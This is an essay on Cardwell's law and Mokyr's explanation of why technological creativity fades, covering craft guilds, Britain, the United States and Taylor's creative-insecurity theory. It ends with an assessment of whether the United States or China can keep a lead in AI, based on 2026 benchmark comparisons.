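# Cardwell's law and whether AI leaders can keep their technological lead

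## What Cardwell's law says and how Mokyr explains it

Cardwell's law is the claim that no society, left to itself, stays technologically creative for more than a historically short time. A technologically creative society is one that can keep producing and adopting new techniques. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, of Northwestern University, named the law after Donald Cardwell (1919–1998), a British historian of science and technology who worked in Manchester, and built a theory around it. Mokyr received the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for work on technological change and long-run growth. Writers on innovation now cite the law when they ask whether the United States, or any other leading country, can keep its technological lead, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the obvious technology to ask about.

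Cardwell's law comes from one sentence in *Turning Points in Western Technology* (1972), where Cardwell wrote that no nation "has been very creative for more than an historically short period". Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free* quotes this line in discussing whether any country can escape the pattern. Mokyr turned the remark into "Cardwell's Law" in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), a history of technological creativity. In a May 1993 essay for Reason magazine, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law*, Mokyr added a condition, writing that a society is creative only for short periods "when left on its own". This wording covers only a society without neighbours and rivals, whereas Cardwell was generalising about nations that had them.

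Neither version specifies how creative "very creative" is or how long a "historically short period" lasts. Human Progress applies the law to cities as well as nations, and finds that Manchester led the Industrial Revolution for only a few decades, while the Sumerian city of Uruk mattered for many centuries because writing took generations to develop. This looseness makes the law hard to refute, because every leader that has faded counts as evidence for it and any exception may just need more time.

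Three claims travel under the one name:

- **The pattern:** creative periods have been short.
- **The explanation:** incumbents, meaning people and organisations whose income, skills or standing depend on existing techniques, sooner or later block new ones.
- **The exception:** competition between states can overcome that resistance.

Any of these can be true without the others. Human Progress accepts the pattern but attributes it to the loss of peace, openness and economic freedom. Mokyr (1992) also cautions, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, that it would be an exaggeration to call resistance the sole or even the most important cause of Victorian Britain's slowdown.

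Losing creativity is also different from losing a technological lead. A country has a lead when it is ahead of other countries in a technology, and it can lose that lead while remaining creative if others improve faster. Mokyr's 1993 essay does not separate the two. Its examples are seventeenth-century Holland and early nineteenth-century Britain, which "lost their edge and eventually became followers". Becoming followers means they lost their lead, but it does not show that the Dutch or the British stopped inventing. Nor had either country been left on its own.

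### How losers stop a new technique

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Mokyr (1996) asks why societies so often reject techniques that make better or cheaper products, even though economists usually assume that such techniques win. Mokyr answers that the opponents are mostly rational people protecting what they have. In Mokyr's view, replacing an old technique with a new one almost always makes some people better off and others worse off. A society therefore needs a decision rule, which Mokyr calls an "aggregator", to turn conflicting preferences into a single yes or no.

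Mokyr distinguishes three pure decision rules and writes the one that a real society uses as a mixture of them:

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1−α−β)G_V

G_M is the market rule, under which firms adopt the technique if it is profitable. G_D is a decision by some authorised group, which for Mokyr could be a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator or a violent mob. G_V is a vote, such as a referendum in which each person has one ballot. Each of the three equals 1 if it leads to adoption and 0 if it leads to rejection. The weights α and β are at least zero and add up to no more than one, and the vote gets the remaining weight. Mokyr suggests reading the weights as probabilities, or as the share of cases that each arena decides. G is then the chance that society adopts the technique.

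Whether a society adopts a new technique can depend on the rule it uses to decide. Suppose that a technique makes 40 people better off by 10 each and 60 people worse off by 3 each. The gains total 400 and the losses 180, for a net gain of 220. Under the market rule the technique goes ahead because the 40 will pay for it, but in a referendum it fails by 60 votes to 40.

Now suppose the market decides 60% of such cases, an expert agency 30% and referendums 10%. If the agency approves the technique, its chance of adoption is 0.6 + 0.3, or 90%. Opponents who win over the agency cut that to 60%. If they keep the agency on their side and also get the law amended so that the market decides only 20% of cases and the agency 70%, the chance drops to 20%. Mokyr thinks all resistance consists of these two kinds of struggle, one over the decision rules and one within them.

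Compensation could end the conflict. If each of the 40 winners pays 4.50, the 180 collected exactly covers the losses. If each pays 6, every loser receives 4 and comes out 1 ahead, while every winner still keeps 4, so all 100 people have a reason to vote yes. Mokyr says direct compensation is rare because someone has to identify the losers and measure their losses, the losers have an incentive to act in ways that raise their claims, and the winners have to organise themselves to pay. He reads farm supports and welfare systems in rich countries partly as indirect compensation for groups harmed by industrialisation and, later, deindustrialisation.

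Losers without compensation have good reason to go outside the market, because they can't oppose a technique within it. Supporters can buy the technique, but opponents can only decline to buy it, which looks the same as indifference and doesn't stop anyone else from buying. A technique can therefore spread even when it does more harm than good. If each loss in the example were 8 instead of 3, total losses would be 480 and total gains 400, but the same 40 people would still buy it.

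Majority votes can block a useful technique, but a small group with much to lose may be a greater danger. Mokyr observed in 1992 that consumers are almost always the final beneficiaries of technological change, so the gains tend to be thin and widespread while the losses fall heavily on a few. In an invented example, 95 people gain 4 each and 5 people lose 40 each. The society is ahead by 180, and a referendum would pass the technique by 95 to 5. But each loser has ten times as much at stake as each winner, and five people can organise far more easily than ninety-five. Most of the winners will not think it worth their while to master the details of an intricate technology, which Mokyr calls being "rationally indifferent". The five losers therefore have a better chance of blocking the technique through a committee or a licensing board than through a referendum.

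Groups facing concentrated losses from a new technology do not always succeed in resisting it. Mokyr writes that the power loom threatened British handloom weavers as seriously as any machine ever threatened a group, yet they failed to slow it despite riots in the 1820s. At about the same time, farm labourers slowed the spread of threshing machines through the "Captain Swing" riots. Groups did best when their members lived close together, worked in old industries and had experience of acting collectively. The attitude of the authorities was crucial because the contest took place outside the market.

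In a footnote, Mokyr gives a real example where the decision rule seems to have mattered, the fluoridation of drinking water. American towns began adding fluoride in 1945, and by 1992 about 62% of Americans on public water supplies had fluoridated water. Adoption was generally lower in western states that decided by referendum instead of leaving the question to elected representatives, such as California (16%) and Nevada (2%). The comparison is only suggestive, because mistrust of big government, which Mokyr also mentions, may lead voters both to reject fluoridation and to insist on referendums.

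The market is not always the best judge. Mokyr says it is "by no means certain" that a larger α makes a society more creative, since some techniques need more capital, or more coordination between firms, than a market will provide. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, also says that there could be a serious inconsistency between democracy and continuous innovation, but adds that in the twentieth century totalitarian societies by and large did even worse.

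### Who resists, and when resistance is useful

Mokyr finds comparatively few cases in which the owners of old machines fought new ones, even though faster invention cuts the value of equipment they have already paid for and cannot convert to another use. They take a loss on the old machines, but they can buy the new ones and share in the higher profits. During the Industrial Revolution, steam power reduced the value of the river sites that Lancashire mill owners held, and the mill owners bought steam engines. Owners may well resist where only some producers can raise the money for new equipment, or where patents shut existing firms out. In the eighteenth century, Norwegian fishermen opposed a more productive method of fishing with multiple lines, which only the better-off among them could afford.

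Skills differ from machines because nobody can sell an old skill and buy a new one. People acquire skills over a lifetime and learn new ones less easily as they age, so a technique that makes a craft obsolete permanently lowers a worker's expected earnings. Mokyr therefore sees much more scope for conflict over skills than over machines. The next generation will adapt, but that does not help older workers. Early factories relied on children and teenagers partly because they learned the new work and its discipline more readily than established artisans did. A 1992 model by the economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, which Mokyr cites, formalizes this point. In the model, all capital consists of skills tied to one technology, and older workers who have invested in a threatened skill do best by trying to block its replacement.

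Workers may resist new techniques even if their pay holds up, because these can destroy status, break up communities and take away control over the working day. A union may also oppose a machine that would benefit its members as a bargaining tactic, until it has secured a larger share of the proceeds. Mokyr also includes intellectuals who have no direct economic stake and object on moral or social grounds. Some opponents want a different new technique rather than the old one. Mokyr treats that as a dispute over the direction of technological change, not over whether it should happen.

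Mokyr is less sympathetic to the general fear of mass unemployment. He says it did not come true in the cases that historians have studied most, and nineteenth-century Britain had no lasting rise in structural unemployment. But the 1992 paper grants that the new jobs "were never the same as the old ones", and that people suffered while they looked for work. Many people can therefore have good reasons to resist new technology even if the economy gains jobs overall.

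The abstract of Mokyr's 1996 paper describes resistance to new technology as in many cases logical, and possibly even a "socially beneficial source of stability". Mokyr points out that most innovations fail, so a society that tried every hare-brained idea would be ruined, while one that tried none "would still be living in the stone age". Nobody can tell in advance which ideas will fail. Mokyr's example of too little resistance is the American aircraft industry after the First World War, where constant redesign probably delayed a standard, mass-produced plane that would have made flying cheaper. Resistance to a technology therefore does not by itself show that a country is in decline.

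### From blocked techniques to stagnation

Mokyr offers several explanations for how blocking individual techniques can lead to a much larger effect, the end of a society's creativity. In 1992 he noted that inventors respond to their prospects, so strong resistance discourages new ideas from appearing at all. He also argues that incumbents don't have to fight each invention separately if schools teach conformity and make deviance risky, because decision-makers will already be biased against new inventions.

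Success also creates new incumbents. The scribes who opposed the printing press in the 1460s soon lost, but according to Mokyr, the printers' guilds that replaced them froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. This is the most useful part of the theory for explaining why creative periods end, because constant resistance would not explain why a society is creative at first and sluggish later. The struggle over rules helps to explain how such periods begin. While the defenders of old techniques control the rules, they block almost every innovation. Many innovations then arrive together when the defenders lose control, which Mokyr compares to a dam breaking.

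Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, modelled the struggle in a simulation based on urn models. A textbook urn model draws coloured balls from an urn and changes the contents after each draw, so that early results shift the later odds. In Mokyr's simulation, pressure groups try to use the political system to suppress innovation, chance plays a part, and institutions adapt as the contest goes on. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy moves "inexorably" to an absorbing barrier of technological stagnation, a state it cannot leave once it has entered.

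A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than Mokyr's simulation, shows why stagnation is eventually certain. If a lone economy has a 10% risk of permanent stagnation in each generation, the chance that it is still creative after ten generations is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. After thirty generations the chance is 4%, and it keeps falling towards zero. A smaller risk would delay stagnation but not prevent it, as long as the risk stays constant and stagnation is permanent. Whether real societies stagnate irreversibly is a historical question that no simulation can settle.

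Mokyr then asked what happens when several economies compete, and found that Cardwell's law fails for the group as a whole even if it holds for each economy separately. The number of economies can't explain this result, because adding more only delays the end of creativity. If five economies each run the 10% risk independently, the chance that at least one is still creative is 88% after ten generations but only 19% after thirty. Extra economies help even less if the same shock can stall several of them at once.

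Creativity is more likely to survive if creative economies can restart a stalled rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stalled economy has a 20% chance of becoming creative again in each generation as long as at least one other is still creative. Stagnation is then permanent only if all the economies are stalled at once. Starting with five creative economies, the chance that at least one is creative after thirty generations rises from 19% to more than 90%.

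In the 1993 essay that SKMurphy excerpts, Mokyr argues that two threats gave European rulers a reason to overrule their own conservatives: a rival nation might adopt a new idea first, and inventive subjects might leave if they were treated badly. Large closed empires, in which he includes China, Russia and the Ottoman state, lacked that pressure and could not sustain their creativity. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr extends the argument from machines to ideas. Europe's division into independent, competing states made it almost impossible for rulers and organised religion to suppress unorthodox thought, because thinkers could move to another country.

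Trade also pushes countries to adopt new techniques, since protected industries often keep using obsolete ones. Mokyr considers an open economy by far the best guarantee of up-to-date methods, though not a necessary one. Britain was protectionist until the 1840s, and the United States was in the late nineteenth century, yet both readily adopted new techniques.

The exception is ambiguous. Competition might keep each country creative by forcing its government to face down incumbents, or it might keep only the group creative, as one country after another takes the lead and loses it. In the second case, competition would do little to help the current leader keep its lead. This reading is closer to The Christian Science Monitor's *Technological Creativity*, which attributes the West's success to political and mental diversity and describes the result as "an everchanging panorama of technologically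 creative societies".

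## Testing the law on past technological leaders

Whether past leaders confirm Cardwell's law depends on choices that Cardwell and Mokyr left open. Anyone testing the law has to decide whether to follow cities, nations or civilisations, how to measure creativity, how long a "short" period can last, and whether a country still counts as creative after others overtake it.

Cardwell's law fits the record best when applied to small units such as cities. In an Econlib essay on the law and cities, Chelsea Follett points to Houston, which helped to lead space exploration for a few decades, and Tokyo, a world capital of technology in the 1980s before decades of economic stagnation. But the United States kept inventing after Houston's best years ended. Follett also writes that the San Francisco Bay Area "has lost its crown", but OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, which shows how easy it is to write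 off a leader too soon. The law fits badly when applied to a whole civilisation, because Europe stayed creative for centuries while the lead passed from one country to another.

How innovation is measured matters just as much. Craftsmen before the Industrial Revolution rarely published their improvements, so patent counts miss most of them. *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein, 1998) compares tracing such an improvement to finding the inventor of a joke. Productivity figures capture some of these improvements. Epstein cites an estimate that output per worker in high-quality woollens rose by about 240% between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries. Over some 360 years, that is about a third of one percent a year, a rate that looks creative by the standards of most of the Middle Ages but stagnant by those of the nineteenth century.

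Mokyr's 2019 lecture *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* dates Britain's technological leadership to 1760–1850, and Epstein dates the Dutch Golden Age to about 1580–1680. Both periods fit the law if "short" means about a century. In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor compares countries by patents per head, giving more weight to patents that later ones cite often. For 1970–2012, Taylor puts both Britain and the Netherlands among the "mid-level innovators", alongside France and Denmark. Britain and the Netherlands confirm the law if creativity means leading other countries, but not if it means continuing to produce new techniques.

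### Craft guilds

Craft guilds were associations of master artisans, backed by law, that controlled many urban trades in Europe from about 1100 until at least the 1790s. They are the standard example of incumbents preventing a technique from changing. Mokyr attributes this to the guilds' rules on prices, procedures and participation.

An invented example shows how guild rules on prices and methods together discouraged invention. Every weaver in a town sells cloth for 10 that costs 8 to make, and one weaver finds a loom that cuts the cost to 5. In a free market, this weaver could charge 7 and take the others' customers. A guild price of 10 prevents that, but the loom still raises the profit on each cloth from 2 to 5. A rule that dictates exactly how to make cloth removes that gain too, because the weaver can't use the loom. Guilds also restricted entry and required years of apprenticeship,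 which kept out people with ideas from other trades. These limits worked more slowly, but Mokyr suspects they did the most harm in the long run.

Mokyr documents several attempts by guilds to block a technique. In 1772 the printers' guild took legal action that stopped a member from building an improved press. But guilds needed the support of the authorities, and two of them lost without it. In the 1560s the armourers of Paris, who held the exclusive right to make defensive weapons, stopped three coppersmiths from making a better helmet, but King Charles IX overruled them. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a new way to make bentwood furniture, for not being a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed once his workshop gained the status of an "Imperial privileged factory".

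Epstein thinks this picture misrepresents guilds, and argues that their main purpose was to make apprenticeship work by stopping masters and apprentices from cheating each other over a long training. In this account, new techniques were a mostly unintended result, and they spread as skilled workers moved from town to town. Epstein also argues that some famous refusals of new technology were sensible. In the late thirteenth century, makers of fine cloth resisted the fulling mill, a water-powered machine for finishing cloth, because early mills damaged good fabric. They dropped their opposition once the machine improved. Guilds also had less power than their rulebooks suggest. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to one.

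Epstein accepts that guilds sometimes blocked innovations, mainly in recessions, where small producers dominated, or where merchants and the state wanted strict rules for exports. In seventeenth-century London, wholesalers and master weavers introduced ribbon looms up to eight times as productive as the old ones, despite fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen in the same guild. In Venice, Epstein says, craftsmen proposed cheaper ways of dyeing cloth and building ships, but state regulators rejected them to protect the city's reputation for quality. On this account the Venetian guilds were not to blame, but other incumbents may have been, since the merchant oligarchy behind the regulators had its own stake in the old methods.

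Mokyr, replying to a draft of Epstein's paper, saw no contradiction in guilds both passing on skills and resisting change. In his view, many guilds began with useful functions and became conservative later. Printing fits that sequence, as Epstein reports that productivity in Lyon's heavily guilded book industry rose by around 750% between about 1500 and 1572, or 3% a year, two centuries before the printers' guild blocked the improved press.

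Later research has mostly contradicted Epstein. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie concludes that guilds hindered innovation on balance, and disputes that they were needed for training. In the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen, for example, fewer than one in ten new masters had served a guild apprenticeship. More than half were untrained sons of masters, and another third had bought their way in.

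Ogilvie's strongest evidence comes from comparing places with and without guilds:

- In Normandy by 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing and all of the woollen, glass, paper and metal industries had settled in small areas free of guilds.
- Leiden restricted or banned textile guilds, and its manufacturers introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797.
- The machines of the Industrial Revolution first came into use in English towns without guilds, such as Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds.
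- In the Rhineland, manufacturers got round the guilds by obtaining factory permits from neighbouring states, which is Mokyr's argument about political fragmentation on a very small scale.

These towns differed in other ways too, and manufacturers may have chosen some of them for cheap land, water or coal. But the same pattern appears in many trades and countries, so it is hard to dismiss.

The dispute extends to individual industries. Epstein counts Dutch shipbuilding among the guild trades that led in innovation. AIER, an American free-market research institute, quotes Ogilvie's finding that the industry made no major design improvements after about 1630, and that almost all new ships came from the Zaanstreek, a district without guilds.

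Ogilvie's 2019 book rests on far more evidence, with 17,384 observations from 23 European societies over nine centuries, according to Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*. In *The European Guilds*, a review of the book, the historian Jan de Vries (2019) notes that 706 of these observations concern innovation and that the database mixes actual events with rules and the claims of interested parties. De Vries also asks how large the harm was, since every economy has groups that seek privileges.

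For Cardwell's law, the timing of the harm guilds did matters as much as its size. If guilds imposed the same burden for seven centuries, they cannot explain why a country became creative in one century and lost its creativity in another, but changes in their power might. English and Dutch authorities gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges after about 1500, while French, Spanish and most German rulers kept enforcing them, and the book finds that Britain and the Low Countries grew faster. De Vries is not convinced that weaker guilds explain the faster growth, because north-western Europe differed from the rest of the continent in so many other ways.

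### Britain's rise and loss of the lead

English guilds lost much of their political support after the Civil War of the 1640s but remained the main source of specialised training until at least the 1750s. Epstein suggests this combination gave England its technological edge, because guilds could still teach but could no longer easily enforce restrictions. This explanation also fits Mokyr's argument in his 2019 lecture that Britain led because its engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights were better than anyone else's. Weak resistance and strong skills may both have mattered, and the British case alone is not enough to separate their effects.

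Landowners were potentially more dangerous opponents than guilds, because they controlled Parliament. In *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, Mokyr and Nye (2007) ask why an elite that might have opposed change promoted it, even at the expense of its class interests. Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood offer one answer in *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, published in Works in Progress. The Glorious Revolution of 1688 made Parliament supreme over the monarch. Parliament then met every year and passed far more laws, going from about 25 acts per session before 1689 to 50–75 by the 1720s and eventually 200.

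Many of these acts removed vetoes over the use of land. A single holdout could once block any reorganisation of common land, but by the 1740s Parliament would approve one with the support of 90% of the landowners affected, and later in the century with 75%. It also passed 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830, each freeing one family's land from inheritance terms that prevented its sale or improvement. Other acts let trusts charge tolls to improve roads. Dimitruk and Southwood estimate that better roads, rivers and canals together cut transport costs by 75%.

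In the terms of Mokyr's theory, Parliament changed the decision rule and compensated many of those who might have lost. Compensation was easier than usual because the losers were mostly landowners with documented property, and the legislators belonged to the same class. But some people with poorly defined rights to common land lost them without adequate compensation. These acts concerned land and transport, so they show how Britain removed obstacles to industry but not how it dealt with workers whose skills machines had replaced.

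The end of Britain's lead is harder to attribute to resistance. Mokyr reports that organised labour slowed technical progress in mining, shipbuilding and cotton weaving. The boilermakers' union, for example, limited the use of pneumatic machinery in shipyards after 1900. Unions often allowed a new machine in return for concessions that made it less profitable. But employers were also to blame. Mokyr cites the historians Donald Coleman and Christine MacLeod, who judged that labour's resistance reinforced employers' growing apathy about new techniques. Unions do not always slow technical progress. In Sweden and Germany after 1945, large unions joined coalitions to raise productivity because their members gained enough from it.

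The timing is evidence against resistance as the main cause of Britain losing its lead. Mokyr dates the end of British leadership to 1850, but his shipyard examples come from after 1900 and the newspaper disputes he cites are from the 1970s. Unions may have made Britain's later performance worse, but they can hardly have ended a lead that was already gone. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts more weight on how widely a country spreads new techniques and the skills to use them.

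Britain could also have lost its lead without any failure of its own. Suppose a leader is 30% more productive than a follower and improves by 1% a year. A follower that improves by 2% a year, partly by copying, will overtake it in about 27 years, even though the leader never slows down. Britain's loss of the lead therefore supports the claim that leads are short much better than it supports Mokyr's explanation.

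### The United States and the missing time limit

The United States is the most obvious possible exception to Cardwell's law. Historians usually date its industrial lead from the decades around 1900, so it has lasted longer than the Dutch Golden Age or the ninety years Mokyr gives for British leadership. Taylor's patent charts, which cover 1970 to 2012, use the United States as the baseline and plot every other country on a scale that stops at the American level.

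This record doesn't refute the law, which sets no time limit. The United States is also a poor test of Mokyr's version, because it has always had foreign rivals.

Adding a time limit makes the law testable. Suppose that a leader runs the same risk of losing its lead every year, and that the American lead began in 1900. The table shows how likely the American lead would be to last 125 years, given an assumed average length for such leads. It also shows when the chance of the lead surviving would fall below 5%, which is low enough to reasonably reject that average.

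| Assumed average length of a lead | Chance of lasting 125 years | Chance falls below 5% around |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | under 2% | 1990 |
| 50 years | 8% | 2050 |
| 90 years | 25% | 2170 |

If leads last a few decades on average, as Follett finds for modern cities, the United States has already led for longer than the law would predict. If they last about as long as Britain's did, the American record is unsurprising and would not contradict the law for another century and a half. There have been too few national leaders to settle which average is right, and people who cite the law tend to choose leaders that have already lost their lead.

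The American record might also be compatible with Mokyr's theory, because the United States consists of many states, which can try different policies and are harder for one interest group to capture than a single central government. That would give the country some of the advantages of a divided Europe. Taylor compares changes in decentralisation with changes in innovation across 45 countries, but counts this explanation among the theories about domestic institutions that fail to explain which countries innovate.

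### Taylor's rival explanation: creative insecurity

Taylor opens *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) with Cardwell's law and asks why some countries are better at science and technology than others. He argues that good institutions are not enough. He lists 20 countries, including India, Spain, Australia and Norway, that had been strong democracies for at least thirty years without becoming top innovators. Institutions and networks of skilled people do help, but governments need a reason to build them.

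Taylor argues that governments have a reason to support innovation when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, a condition he calls creative insecurity. Like Mokyr, he expects the losers from new technology to use politics to resist it. A government that fears a foreign enemy has a reason to overrule them, because innovation strengthens its defence industry. A government whose country depends on imported food or fuel has a similar reason, because innovative exports earn the foreign currency to pay for them.

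Taylor measures innovation by citation-weighted patents and scores each country's "threat balance" from 1, for strongly domestic threats, to 5, for strongly external ones. The score is lower for countries with frequent strikes, high inequality or a recent civil war, and higher for those that depend on imported food and energy or have a long recent history of foreign conflict. Taylor reports that countries under greater military threat tended to have higher innovation rates in 1975–1995. The "rapid innovators" in the patent data are Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, all small places with larger or hostile neighbours.

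A correlation of this kind cannot show that threats cause innovation, but other researchers have found supporting evidence. In *Innovation and Threats*, Brummer (2022) used regressions and found that external threats raised national innovation rates across different specifications and periods. Daniel Aum and Fei-Ling Wang found mixed results for China when they looked at policies and research spending instead of patents. According to Georgia Tech's summary of their study, *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, China pushed harder for innovation when external threats exceeded internal ones, as Taylor's theory implies, but also when the external threats receded. Aum and Wang proposed "creative ambition", a desire for global power and influence, as a second motive.

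An unsigned review, also titled *The Politics of Innovation*, praises the book but objects that its theory depends on how threatened leaders felt, a qualitative judgment on which historians may disagree. The reviewer adds that the threat has to be serious but fairly long-term, since a country facing imminent attack would put everything into immediate defence. Without an independent measure of threat, a researcher who knows that a country innovated could always find a suitable threat.

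Taylor does make forecasts. In another review, *The Elephant in the Room*, Clements reports that Taylor predicts success for Finland and Japan and disappointment for Russia and Saudi Arabia over the two decades after the book. Unlike Cardwell's law, these forecasts have a deadline, in the mid-2030s. Clements also notes that Taylor warns against inventing foreign enemies to encourage research and suggests that a challenge such as climate change could serve instead.

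Taylor and Mokyr agree that foreign competition can overcome the losers' resistance. On *Episode 198* of the unSILOed Podcast, Taylor said that without competition people end up with "protective turf building" that stagnates over time.

Mokyr and Taylor differ on what kind of competition keeps a country creative. Mokyr thinks peaceful rivals may be enough, since they too can adopt new ideas first and attract inventors. Taylor's theory requires the outside threat to outweigh domestic conflict. If two countries have the same rivals, the one with worse strikes and inequality could therefore become less creative. A leader could also lose its creativity if its domestic conflicts grew, even if its rivals stayed as strong as before. Follett disagrees with Taylor more sharply, arguing that war diverts inventors towards weapons and prevents them from collaborating. She suggests that the Second World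 War may have delayed the computer by separating Konrad Zuse in Berlin from Alan Turing in Britain.

The United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 is an awkward case for Taylor. It had lost its main military threat, yet no other country had displaced it in his patent charts by 2012. Taylor could reply that economic competition from Japan and then China replaced the Soviet threat. To check that, a researcher would have to compare how threatening those rivals seemed to American leaders at the time with how worried the same leaders were about conflict at home.

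## Judging whether the United States or China can keep a lead in AI

At the end of 2026 the United States leads China in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, probably by four to nine months. Cardwell's law is about whether a society stays creative, not whether it holds a technological lead, and both countries are plainly creative in AI now, so the law can't be used to predict who will be ahead next year. Mokyr's reasons why creativity fades are more useful for judging whether either country can stay near the front for decades.

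### The size of the lead

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months.

Tests of individual Chinese models in 2026 gave similar results. In April the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

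In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), captures the reaction, but the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that K3 was still 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The British and American governments (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) jointly tested models by having them attack a simulated corporate network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

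In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. This is the newest figure, but it is a warning rather than a measurement. Ahmed cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one.

The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These figures don't form a series, since the last two were both reported as record lows although the April figure was lower than either.

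Percentages also shrink when a test is too easy to separate the models. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, vary greatly with the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
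| Rewriting software in another language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 |

Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private test may be the fairest comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, saw a similar effect in October when it revised its index to rely mostly on private material. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46.

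Ordinary users may notice less of a difference. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In mid-November the top Chinese model in Arena's overall ranking was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, 39 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the standard Elo formula, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time.

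According to scaling01, a lag in months can also mean either how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score. Suppose the leader scores 160 today and scored 150 five months ago, and the follower has just reached 150. The follower is five months behind by the first measure, but if it gains 12 points a year, it needs another ten months to reach 160. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, while scaling01 expected Chinese companies to match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its release. Longer forecasts are even less reliable. When scaling01 extended past trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never caught up on Epoch AI's.

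These comparisons are between countries, and first place is much less secure among companies. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Google's models held the top three places on Arena. All three companies are American, so the United States keeps its lead whichever of them is ahead. A company's decline is relevant to Cardwell's law only if no other company in the same country takes its place.

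According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is ahead in advanced computing power, while China has deep engineering talent and cheap models. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, says China has half the world's AI engineers. Chips are China's main weakness, though perhaps a shrinking one. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

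It is harder to tell which country leads in using AI. Gul notes that models from the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year. But traffic on one marketplace is weak evidence of how factories, hospitals and offices in either country use AI.

### Who applies the law to AI

Few writers on the AI race cite Cardwell's law by name. Follett cites it, but she writes about cities and technology in general, and Taylor's book came out in 2016, before the current race.

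Warnings that the American lead may not last are much more common. In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) calls the American position "perilous", partly because he thinks President Trump is dismantling policies that could hold China back. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges closer work with allies. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) recommends wider adoption of AI, careful export controls and no regulation based on exaggerated risks. American Global Strategies comes closest to Mokyr's argument because it blames obstacles at home, chiefly overregulation and fiscal dysfunction.

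These writers treat the loss of the lead as a danger that good policy can prevent, while Cardwell thought short creative periods were normal for nations. Their warnings are also arguments for policies they favour, so they add little evidence for the law.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a fuller historical argument in *How Progress Ends* (2025). He thinks decentralised societies are better at exploring new technologies because many people can try different ideas, while bureaucracies are better at scaling up an idea that already works. A country stagnates when its institutions suit one task and its economy needs the other. Frey's cases include Song China, the Dutch Republic, Victorian Britain and the Soviet Union, and he worries about both the United States and China today. On this view, the AI contest depends partly on what work remains. American decentralisation should help if AI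 still needs new ideas, but China's state may have the advantage if the main job is to spread known methods.

### Two rivals and many competitors

In Mokyr's simulation, competing economies kept one another creative even though a lone economy always stagnated. Rivalry over AI seems to push both governments to act. Williams describes the United States turning to industrial policy and export controls, and Xi Jinping reorganising China's economy around AI and other "new productive forces".

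But two rivals give much less protection against stagnation than several. With the invented risks of stalling and restarting used earlier, the chance that at least one economy is still creative after thirty generations is more than 90% with five economies but less than a third with two. If JPMorganChase is right that AI is "fundamentally a two-country race", the present contest gives much less protection than Mokyr's divided Europe did.

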